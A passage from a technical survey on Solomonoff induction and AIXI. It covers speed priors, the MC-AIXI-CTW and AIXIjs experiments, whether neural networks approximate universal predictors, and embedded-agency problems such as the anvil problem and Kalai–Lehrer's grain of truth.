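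- S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where each sum runs over the programs that print x, and ≈ means equality up to a constant factor. A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a weight of about one in a thousand under M, one in a million under S_Kt and one in a billion under S_Fast. Under S_Kt, all the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

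For data that a program can generate quickly, the penalty for time adds little to the loss. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The total log loss of S_Kt is then at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits, which is about 1,040 bits after a million rounds and 1,060 after a billion, compared with 1,000 for M. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so a forecaster who uses S_Kt makes at most 1,040 wrong guesses in the first million rounds. For S_Fast the limit is about 2,040, apart from a constant.

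S_Kt also works for random data if a program can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n). Filan and colleagues show that M's bound for general loss functions, described earlier, also holds for S_Kt, except that the term D, which is constant for M, can grow in proportion to log n.

Filan and colleagues could not prove this for S_Fast, because it counts program length twice. A program that prints n coin flips needs about n bits, so its weight under S_Fast is about 2^(−2n), but the true probability of the flips is 2^(−n). The resulting bound on the extra loss grows by about one bit per round, so it guarantees nothing. They suspect that S_Fast does predict random data less well, but the question is open.

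S_Fast is faster to compute than S_Kt. Both priors can be computed to any relative accuracy by running Levin's phases and adding up the weights of the programs that print x. After k phases, the remaining programs can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast, but they might still add nearly 1/k to S_Kt. For a typical string of 20 bits, S_Fast needs at least about 40 phases, or roughly 10^14 steps. S_Kt needs more than two million phases, and since each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before, the number of steps has over 600,000 digits. In general, the time is exponential in the length of the string for S_Fast and doubly exponential for S_Kt. If a polynomial-time program generates the data, the time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

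By Putnam's argument, no algorithm can calculate either prior in polynomial time on all strings. If one could do so for S_Kt, one could build a sequence by repeatedly adding the bit to which S_Kt assigns lower probability. The sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so a forecaster using S_Kt would make few mistakes on it. This contradicts the construction, which makes every guess wrong.

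Fixing limits on program length and running time in advance avoids this. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that, for suitable limits, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source within them. Filan and colleagues point out that this predictor may fail on a source that needs slightly more time, while S_Kt covers sources with any polynomial running time.

Speed priors give low probability to data that are simple but slow to compute. Suppose the fastest program for a sequence has 100 bits and needs 2^n steps to print the first n bits. M makes at most about 100 wrong guesses on this sequence. Under S_Kt, the program's weight is 2^(−100−n), which falls as fast as the probability of a particular sequence of n fair coin flips, so S_Kt may never learn the pattern. If the program needs only 2^(n/10) steps, the error bound still allows one wrong guess for every ten bits.

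A speed prior can also favor the wrong explanation early on. Take the two programs from the example for Kt, and suppose that they agree on the data so far but differ on the next bit. M gives the 20-bit program about a million times as much weight as the 40-bit one. S_Kt gives the 40-bit program 1,024 times as much weight as its slower rival, so if the slow program is the true law, S_Kt predicts the next bit wrongly. (A later section discusses whether penalizing slow programs protects against malign hypotheses.)

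## Approximations of AIXI that have been run

AIXItl is computable but far too slow to use. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) present what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the form of AIXI's formula but replaces its two computationally demanding parts. It uses a mixture of context trees instead of a mixture of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of searching all of them.

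### Context tree weighting

The agent writes its actions and percepts as bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. A context tree determines how a prediction depends on the preceding bits. A tree with no branches uses one probability for every prediction. A tree of depth one uses one probability after a 0 and another after a 1. Deeper trees use more of the preceding bits, and can use more in some contexts than in others.

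Each leaf of a tree estimates the probability of the next bit by counting the zeros and ones recorded there. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is similar to Laplace's rule from the previous section.

Context tree weighting, a compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, combines all trees up to a chosen depth D. For each context c, it calculates

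P(c) = ½ · P_leaf(c) + ½ · P(c followed by a 0) · P(c followed by a 1).

P_leaf(c) is the probability that a single leaf would assign to all the bits seen in context c. The second term covers trees that look one bit further back. At depth D there are no further branches, so P(c) is P_leaf(c).

Suppose D is 1 and the data are 1010, preceded by a 0 that serves only as context. A single leaf gives these bits the probability ½ · ¼ · ½ · ⅜ = 3/128. The tree with two leaves has seen two ones after zeros and two zeros after ones. Each leaf gives its two bits a probability of ½ · ¾ = 3/8, so the tree gives the data 9/64, or 18/128. The mixture therefore gives the data

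½ · 3/128 + ½ · 18/128 = 21/256.

The tree with two leaves now has 6/7 of the weight. It gives another 1 a probability of 5/6, while the single leaf gives it 1/2, so the mixture's prediction is 11/14, or 79 percent.

With a depth of two, each factor in the second term is an average of two terms. Multiplying them out gives four trees with a weight of 1/8 each, and the single leaf keeps its weight of 1/2. At depth 10 there are about 10^181 trees, but a new bit changes only the 11 nodes on one path through the tree. The method therefore calculates the mixture exactly, in time proportional to the depth for each new bit.

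To model an environment, the agent includes its actions in the context but does not learn to predict them. A shorter paper by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, uses one tree for all the bits of a percept. The longer paper gives each bit its own tree, so that the agent doesn't confuse, say, a reward bit with an observation bit.

### What the trees cannot learn

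Trees with more branches get less weight, just as longer programs do in AIXI's mixture. However, a rule that a short program can state may require a large tree. For example, if the next bit is 1 whenever an odd number of the last ten bits were ones, the tree needs 1,024 leaves. If D is greater than 10, that tree has a weight of 2^(−2047), and the agent must learn the right prediction separately for each leaf.

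The agent cannot learn other patterns at all. For its largest test, a version of Pacman in which each step takes 26 bits, it used a depth of 96 bits, so its predictions depended on fewer than four past steps. If an environment gave a reward at every thousandth step, such an agent would learn how often rewards come but never when to expect one. Veness and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

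The context trees have a narrower guarantee than AIXI's mixture, whose expected total squared prediction error is finite in every computable environment. Veness and colleagues prove a bound on the trees' total error that grows with the logarithm of time, so the average error per step still goes to zero. Their proof requires the environment's rules to stay fixed and depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, all within the trees' depth.

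They also argue that the agent's average reward should approach the best achievable in such environments if no mistake is permanent. They acknowledge that this argument is not completely rigorous. The argument also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, which the agent they tested did not do.

### Searching by simulation

The planning method, ρUCT, adapts an algorithm that had succeeded in computer Go. It builds a search tree by simulating possible futures. Each simulation begins at the present and alternates between choosing an action and drawing a percept from the mixture. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds that history and then chooses actions at random up to a fixed horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average reward for each history and action along the way.

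At a history already in the tree, the simulation first tries every action once. After that, it takes the action a with the highest value of

V̂(a) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(ln T / T_a).

V̂(a) is the average total reward that earlier simulations earned after taking a at this history, m is the number of steps left before the horizon, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. T is the number of simulations that have reached this history, and T_a is the number that then took a. The first term favors actions that have done well, and the second favors actions that few simulations have tried. The constant C sets the balance between them.

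In the safe-or-try example with three steps left, suppose 90 simulations have taken Safe and earned 1.8 on average, while 10 have taken Try and earned 1.2. Dividing by m gives 0.6 and 0.4. If C is 1, Safe scores 0.83 and Try scores 1.08, so the next simulation takes Try. If C is 0.2, Safe scores 0.65 and Try scores 0.54, so the next simulation takes Safe.

The context trees also update during a simulation, as if the imagined percepts had arrived, and the agent reverses these updates afterwards. The search can therefore account for the value of the information an action provides. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge to the values from a full search. In practice, it explores very little of the search tree. In Pacman, with 4 actions and 24-bit percepts, a four-step search has up to 2^104 (about 10^31) possible futures, and the agent ran 500 simulations per action.

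The short horizon also limits exploration. An agent that always looks two steps ahead would never choose Try in the safe-or-try example. Veness and colleagues used horizons of 2 to 12 steps, so they also had the agent take some random actions. In Pacman, about 37 percent of its actions were still random after 100,000 steps.

### Results in small environments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine environments. It started with no model of each environment and had to learn from experience. They then turned off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows the resources it needed to perform optimally or nearly optimally in eight of the environments. The last column gives the score of a simpler planner that used the same context trees and number of simulations. It tried each first action and then acted at random, without building a search tree.

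| Environment | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
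| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent receives a reward of -100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and -1 for listening, which reports the tiger's location correctly 85 percent of the time. If it listens until one side has two more reports than the other, it opens the right door 97 percent of the time and averages a reward of about 1.08 per step. The measured average of 1.12 is slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance over 5,000 steps.

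The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. This earns 0.25 per step, which the agent achieved. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and the best possible average reward against the test opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also reached this average, but only after five million steps.

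The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. The agent starts sitting down and must stand before it can open a door, but listening gives it no information once it is standing, so it has to listen first. In most of the other environments, the simpler planner did about as well. Veness and colleagues suggest that in these environments, learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

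Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier methods. U-Tree groups histories into states according to the rewards that follow them, and Active-LZ predicts with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every environment where they were compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run tic-tac-toe in reasonable time, because it must go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree performed well in most environments but became too slow for long runs. No public version of U-Tree was available, so they wrote their own, and its results may depend partly on their choices.

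### Partially observable Pacman

The ninth environment, a version of Pacman, was much larger, with about 10^60 underlying states. Pacman moves through a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts. It senses only adjacent walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active.

The agent's score rose with experience and the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its short memory and four-step horizon may explain this, since it could not remember or foresee anything that would favor one direction.

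Veness and colleagues also note that the agent did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. This may not have been a mistake, because the rewards they list include none for catching a ghost. The best possible score is unknown, and they report no scores for the rival methods, so the results show that the agent improved but not how well it played.

### What the scores say about AIXI

The experiments show that an ordinary computer can run an exact mixture over a very large set of models, and that an agent can use this mixture to learn and plan in several small environments without a separate program for each.

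These results provide much less evidence about AIXI. In the eight smaller environments, the agent could do well by learning from recent bits, so the tests never required what distinguishes AIXI's mixture, the ability to learn any computable pattern. Good scores also don't show that AIXI would explore enough, because the experimenters added the exploration. A poor score would not count against AIXI either, since the cause could be the trees, the short horizon or too few simulations.

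### Comparing agents in AIXIjs

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares several of the agents from the earlier section on exploration, using the JavaScript program *AIXIjs*. The agents still use ρUCT, but models made for grid mazes replace the context trees. An agent receives a reward of −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall, and, with some probability, 100 whenever it stands on a hidden dispenser.

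Even in such a simple setting, there were too many possible mazes to include them all. A 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile already allows 2^36, or about 70 billion. The first model therefore gave the agent the complete map except for the dispenser's location, which left 100 hypotheses on a 10-by-10 grid. The second model treated each tile as a separate unknown, so the agent also had to learn the layout.

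AIXI's decision rule collected more reward with the second model, although that model gave it less information at the start. With the first model, the agent stayed at the dispenser once it found it. It explored more with the second because it had more to learn, but with both models it had largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20-by-20 maze, it stayed at a worse dispenser and never found the better one.

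Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI's decision rule in these mazes, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee. Part of the reason was that both agents ran the same number of simulations, which gave Thompson sampling less computing time because it plans with only one environment at a time. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action instead. The theorems concern the long run and assume perfect planning, so these results do not contradict them. In most of the tests, the agents planned only six steps ahead, far short of the effective horizon for their discount factor of 0.99.

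The short horizon also made the agent with AIXI's decision rule do worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so 75 percent of the time. With a reliable dispenser, a single visit is enough to rule out a tile, so the agent quickly eliminated all the nearby tiles. The remaining ones were often too far away for any reward to fall within its planning horizon.

### Adding human knowledge

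Veness and colleagues had suggested extending the context trees beyond recent bits by letting branches depend on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). A designer supplies questions written in a formal logic, such as whether the infection rate in some group is above a threshold. The agent selects the questions that help predict rewards and applies context tree weighting to the answers.

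Their main experiment was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people. At each step, the agent could do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population or quarantine some share of it, starting with the people most central in the network. It lost reward for positive tests and for the cost of its actions, and it earned a bonus for ending the epidemic.

The agent chose from 1,489 questions. When the vaccine was weak, it used quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When the vaccine was stronger, it mostly vaccinated, but it kept vaccinating people who could no longer benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues point out that the available questions did not give it enough information to learn that this was useless. When they selected the questions with random forests, a standard statistical method, the agent did not improve with experience.

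The agent beat U-Tree and another method based on decision trees, both of which received the same questions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with neural networks. Their approach lets the agent use facts from far back in its history, but only if someone has supplied a question about them. AIXI doesn't need anyone to supply questions, because its mixture already contains every computable one.

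*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that people can give new knowledge while it is running. The agent turns this knowledge into additional models of its environment. In tests that again included epidemics, it adapted quickly when the knowledge was useful. The paper's guarantee compares the agent's value estimates with those from the best available sequence of models, so it does not ensure good estimates if all the available models are poor.

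The computable version of AIQI that Kim and Lee tested in 2026 also uses context trees, so it too can learn only patterns that such trees can represent.

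## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Context tree weighting computes its mixture exactly, but the mixture contains only tree models. A neural network can instead learn to predict as a mixture would by training on examples from any kind of program. Researchers have made three claims about neural networks, each of which needs its own evidence: that they can be trained to imitate Solomonoff induction, that ordinary networks favor simple functions even before training, and that large language models already approximate Solomonoff induction.

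### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used log loss to train networks to predict the outputs of random programs. If 30 percent of the training sequences that begin with a certain string continue with a 1, a predictor minimizes its average log loss after that string by giving a 1 a probability of 30 percent. If coin flips supply the programs, this percentage approaches the prediction of M_norm, the rescaled universal prior, as the number of sequences grows. A network that minimized the loss perfectly would therefore predict as Solomonoff induction does. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it would have to do its Bayesian updating while reading a sequence.

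Grau-Moya and colleagues used BrainPhoque, a variant of BF with seven instructions. Because random programs may run forever, they limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers adjusted the sampling to make interesting ones 137 times as common. As with the biased coin described earlier, the prior stays universal under mild conditions, but the adjustment amounts to changing the reference machine.

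They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. These included Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and have a fixed-size memory. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had lower log loss than a benchmark predictor. The benchmark gives each sequence only the probability of the program that generated it, after obviously redundant instructions are removed from that program.

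The networks were not given the programs, so beating the benchmark is an achievement. But the benchmark counts only one program for each sequence, while the universal prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print it. If a thousand equally probable programs print a sequence, the benchmark is about 10 bits too high. Beating it therefore does not show how close the networks came to the universal prior.

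Context tree weighting is an optimal predictor for sequences from random context trees, so these sequences allowed an exact comparison between the neural networks and the best possible predictions. The largest Transformer and LSTM matched context tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still did well but the Transformers failed. That failure is a serious limitation for an imitation of Solomonoff induction, whose guarantees cover sequences of any length.

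Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on BrainPhoque outputs helped with other tasks. The Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Later work has sought better random data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts from the observation that noise becomes more useful for training after it has passed through a random program. It shows that, in carefully controlled circumstances, passing the output through more random programs brings its distribution closer to the universal one, although it may not get there even with endless repetition. Ebtekar and colleagues report that Cowsik and others (2026) let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network.

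### Small average errors can hide large ones

A real network never minimizes the loss perfectly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds. They measure the network's imperfection by η, the number of bits by which its expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's on sequences drawn from the mixture. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the extra squared error is at most 0.69 · η, but in a single environment μ it can be on the order of η · 2^K(μ).

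To see how both can be true, take a sequence whose opening has a probability of about one in a million (2^(−20)) under the mixture. Suppose a network predicts exactly as the mixture does, except that after this opening it gives each of the next 10,485 bits of the sequence a probability of 1/2. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences, so η is at most 0.01. But if the sequence occurs, each of these predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error (counting both possible symbols), for a total of over 5,200. If the sequence has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the mixture's total is at most about 14.

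The same analysis covers whole families of tasks. If a family makes up a share s of the training data, the network's average squared error on it exceeds that of the best mixture for the family by at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂(1/s)) + √(η/s))².

When η is 0.01, this is about 8.9 for a share of 1 percent and 3.2 for a share of 10 percent. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. They used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

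### Do networks favor simple functions before training?

The no free lunch argument implies that a network that fits its training data could still predict anything on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the random programs alone cannot explain why Grau-Moya's networks did well on sequences they had not seen, and that the networks must also have had suitable inductive biases before training.

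Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis looked for such preferences in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). According to Sterkenburg, they gave networks random weights and recorded which Boolean function each one computed. A Boolean function turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes-or-no output. A function's prior probability is the share of random weight settings that compute it.

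The measure of a function's complexity, K̃, was based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. A function's prior probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃). The choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

This preference for simple functions is strong. A uniform choice among the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs would give each a probability of 2^(−128). If the rule held exactly, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of about one in a million. Mingard and his co-authors suggest that this preference would help explain why networks generalize, if real data are simple in the same sense. They call the similarity to Solomonoff induction qualitative, in that every function remains possible and simpler ones get exponentially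 more weight.

Lempel–Ziv complexity can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. It detects repetition, so it would miss the short program that generates the binary digits of π. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but he sees no use in treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He thinks the result identifies one particular preference, which matches one type of compressor, and that researchers still have to find out which data this preference suits.

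Ebtekar and colleagues cite two possible explanations for such preferences. Buzaglo and others (2024) proved that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random search for weights that fit the data is more likely to find one of these functions. Jacot (2026) relates a measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Small networks and circuits resemble short programs, but nobody has shown that the preference extends to all short programs, or that ordinary training minimizes Jacot's measure.

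### The link to singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, based on theorems by Sumio Watanabe, also connects simplicity with the share of weight settings that work well. It studies Bayesian learning in models where many settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. Let Z_n be the probability that such a model gives to n data points, averaged over its prior on the settings. Under certain conditions,

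−ln Z_n = n · L_n + λ · ln n − (m − 1) · ln ln n + a bounded term,

where L_n is the average log loss of the best setting, λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be lower if near-optimal settings take up more of the parameter space.

Suppose a model has two weights, its predictions depend only on their product, and the best product is 0. Then any setting where either weight is 0 is optimal. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters has λ = 1 and m = 1. After a million data points, the terms with λ and m add 13.8 to the loss of the ordinary model but only 4.3 to that of the product model.

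Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove for a broad class of computable models that

−ln M(data) ≤ −ln Z_n + constant,

where the constant depends on the model but not on n or the data. The learning coefficient therefore appears in an upper bound on the universal prior's log loss.

The proof requires a single machine that works for every n. The machine prints data points forever and uses coin flips to choose the model's parameters with increasing precision. Before the t-th data point, it divides the parameter space into cells so small that the log probability of any data point varies by at most 1/t² within a cell. It picks a cell inside the previous one, with probability proportional to the cell's prior probability, and draws the data point using the parameters at the cell's center. The errors in log probability add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 +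 … = π²/6, or about 1.64. The machine's probability for any data is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of Z_n, and M dominates the machine.

The bound only shows that M cannot do much worse than the model. Dominance ensures this for any computable predictor, so the new contribution is the explicit machine and the role of λ. Showing that a network approximates M would require a bound on how much worse the network can do than M, which might do far better by using a short program that the network cannot represent. The theorem also averages over all parameter settings, while ordinary training produces only one.

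### Language models

The argument that language models approximate Solomonoff induction begins with their training, which minimizes log loss on text from many sources. If each text comes from one of many tasks, a perfectly trained model predicts as a Bayesian mixture of those tasks, weighted by their frequency in the training data. Examples in a prompt then shift the weight towards tasks that fit them. This would explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that one could take this ability as a sign that the model roughly approximates Solomonoff induction.

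However, a Bayesian mixture need not be universal. The frequency of a task in human writing depends on what people write about, not only on the length of a program for it. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage in practice, because random programs rarely produce tasks resembling those people care about. But the training data give no weight to a task that never occurs in them, so a model can learn such a task from a prompt only if something else, such as the network's inductive biases, gives it weight.

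Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that a Transformer cannot run long programs in a single pass, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol it produces. Writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, known as chain of thought, moves it towards being able to carry out any computation. This ability is necessary for imitating Solomonoff induction but far from sufficient, since the model must also prefer short programs. On the related claim that neural networks can approximate any function, they note that histograms can too.

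They also cite papers that compare in-context learning with Bayesian inference, and one that compares it with Solomonoff induction specifically. The success of language models as compressors, described earlier, is also consistent with the idea that neural networks approximate universal predictors. They call all this evidence preliminary.

A language model can also be one component of a method inspired by Solomonoff induction. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose six explanations for each puzzle in a set of small grid puzzles. They weighted each explanation by its accuracy multiplied by a simplicity score, which falls linearly from 1 for the shortest text to 0 for the longest. The longest explanation therefore gets no weight even if it fits perfectly, whereas the universal prior never rules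 out a hypothesis for its length. Barber and colleagues say their method is not universal.

### Fixing a machine and an error

Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. Without a specified machine, the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore does not distinguish them from a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 and never learns.

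He argues that one could therefore describe machine learning at any point in its history as approaching Solomonoff's ideal, whatever methods it was using. He grants that the ideal may have motivated some researchers, but he thinks the advice to "approximate Solomonoff induction" amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible".

Ebtekar and colleagues address part of this objection. Goldblum and others (2024) had attributed the success of neural networks to the low complexity of both real data and trained models. Like Sterkenburg, Ebtekar and colleagues ask what this complexity is relative to, and their answer is the information a predictor already has. For a trained language model, this could include its training data or its weights. But their theorem guarantees only that Solomonoff induction with access to this information does at least about as well as the language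 model. It does not limit how much worse the language model does, so it provides a standard of comparison but does not show that language models come close to it.

The claim would have content if someone named a machine in advance and measured a model's error on it. Li and Teng's η is a suitable measure, though they do not discuss Sterkenburg. One would run random programs on the machine, give their outputs to the model as prompts, and compare the model's average log loss with that of the machine's prior. Nobody can calculate that prior for all programs, but one can calculate it for short ones. BrainPhoque has about 330 million programs of up to ten instructions. Running each for 1,000 steps takes at most 330 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do.

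Such a test should include context tree weighting and standard compressors to show whether a language model comes closer to the prior than they do. It should also report errors separately for programs of different lengths, since a small average error can hide large errors on rare sequences.

A good result on one machine might not carry over to another. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, an environment's weight can differ between them by a factor of up to 4^c. With η = 0.01 and c = 10, Li and Teng's upper bound on the average extra error rises from 0.007 on the original machine to about 7,900 on the other. The actual error may be much smaller, but only tests on several machines could show this.

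## Agents inside their environment and among other agents

AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so no environment in the mixture contains AIXI. An environment in the mixture can still contain a computable approximation of AIXI or a table of its first thousand actions. This matters because a real agent is part of the world it acts in, and that world may contain other agents that reason as it does.

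### The boundary around the agent

AIXI assumes that actions and percepts are its only contact with the world and that nothing else can affect how it chooses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player.

The computer that runs a real agent is a physical object, and heat, radiation or another program can change what it does. It is also smaller than the world around it, so it cannot calculate everything that happens there. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, no longer expects the theory of AIXI to help with limited computing power, because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide what is worth calculating. He thinks the theory can still help us understand physical interference.

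Nate Soares illustrated the problem with a game called "Heating Up". An agent may take one prize from a box, or try to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could not recognize the danger because it does not model itself as hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations could learn that long ones produce heat, just as it learns any other effect of its actions.

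### The anvil problem

The anvil problem is a harder case. If a machine could run AIXI, would AIXI avoid an action that would drop an anvil on that machine?

It might. The mixture includes environments like H in the safe-or-try example, where one action ends all reward, and AIXI avoids the anvil if such environments have enough weight. Milder accidents can add to that weight. If a knock to the camera has blurred AIXI's view and lowered its rewards, simple hypotheses may predict that a heavier blow does more harm. But AIXI cannot test this prediction and survive, so its prior determines how far it generalizes from small accidents to fatal ones. (Some hypotheses also stop producing percepts, which a later section discusses as a model of death.)

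Even then, AIXI cannot represent what would happen. In its hypotheses, an anvil can stop its actions from having any effect, but the agent still always chooses the best action. That assumption is wrong whenever damage changes which action the agent chooses.

Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose cleaning in such a room earns 1 per step, ramming the wall earns 0, and working elsewhere earns 0.6, and that radiation makes the robot ram the wall nine times out of ten. If the history records the ramming as the robot's own action, AIXI correctly learns that cleaning earns 1 and ramming earns 0. It therefore keeps going back to the room, planning to clean every time, and earns 0.1 per step on average.

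One repair, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, is to recalculate what the agent would have chosen at each past step. The history then shows that the robot chose to clean and usually earned nothing, and AIXI can learn this as an ordinary fact about the room. Another approach is to have the agent predict its own actions.

### An AIXI that also predicts its actions

The most direct way to do this is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it, so they attempted one. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses this prior to predict each percept from the history and the latest action, then follows the policy with the highest expected reward.

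AIXI chooses its actions using a calculation that none of its hypotheses can carry out, so the usual theorems do not guarantee that it learns to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and gives a reward equal to the action. The actions and rewards form a copying sequence like those of Lattimore and colleagues, so for some sequence of actions, the universal prior's probability for the correct reward falls below a fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The probability of all the correct rewards together therefore goes to zero. If the fixed number were 0.9, a hundred such steps would reduce it to less than 1 in 30,000. AIXI's ordinary mixture contains this environment as a short program, so the probability it gives to all the correct rewards together always stays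 above a fixed positive number.

This does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly. The harmful sequence of actions is incomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. The best policy in this environment is to choose 1 every time, and the universal prior easily learns to predict an endless run of ones.

Rescaling the predictions, as Solomonoff did, removes the failure in deterministic environments. The probability of the correct percept then approaches 1 whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open. They also have no bound on how fast joint AIXI learns.

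Neither theorem covers damage to the agent. Joint AIXI learns from its past actions but still plans as if it will control all its future ones, so it would make the same mistake as the robot.

### Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth

Prediction also becomes harder when the world contains another agent that makes its own predictions. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Their "grain of truth" condition requires each player's prior to give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. If this condition holds and every player maximizes expected reward, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

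The condition is easy to meet for some small sets of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, that player receives 5 and the other 0. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount Kalai and Lehrer's example of "grim trigger" strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each of these strategies cooperates until a chosen step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If a patient player is almost certain that the other will first defect at step 10, its best reply is to defect from step 9. That reply is also a grim trigger strategy, so each player can correctly expect the other to use one.

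When two AIXIs interact, each assigns zero prior weight to an environment containing the other, because its mixture includes only environments that a program can approximate from below, and an environment containing another AIXI is not one of these. No amount of data can raise a weight of zero. AIXI's convergence theorem therefore does not apply, and neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

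*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing agent to the mixture does not solve the problem. If we give the first agent a hypothesis that contains the second, the first agent's beliefs change, so its best policy may change too. The second agent may then have no hypothesis that contains this new policy, and adding one may change the second agent's policy in turn. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that contains the best policies of agents that use that same set.

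### Reflective oracles

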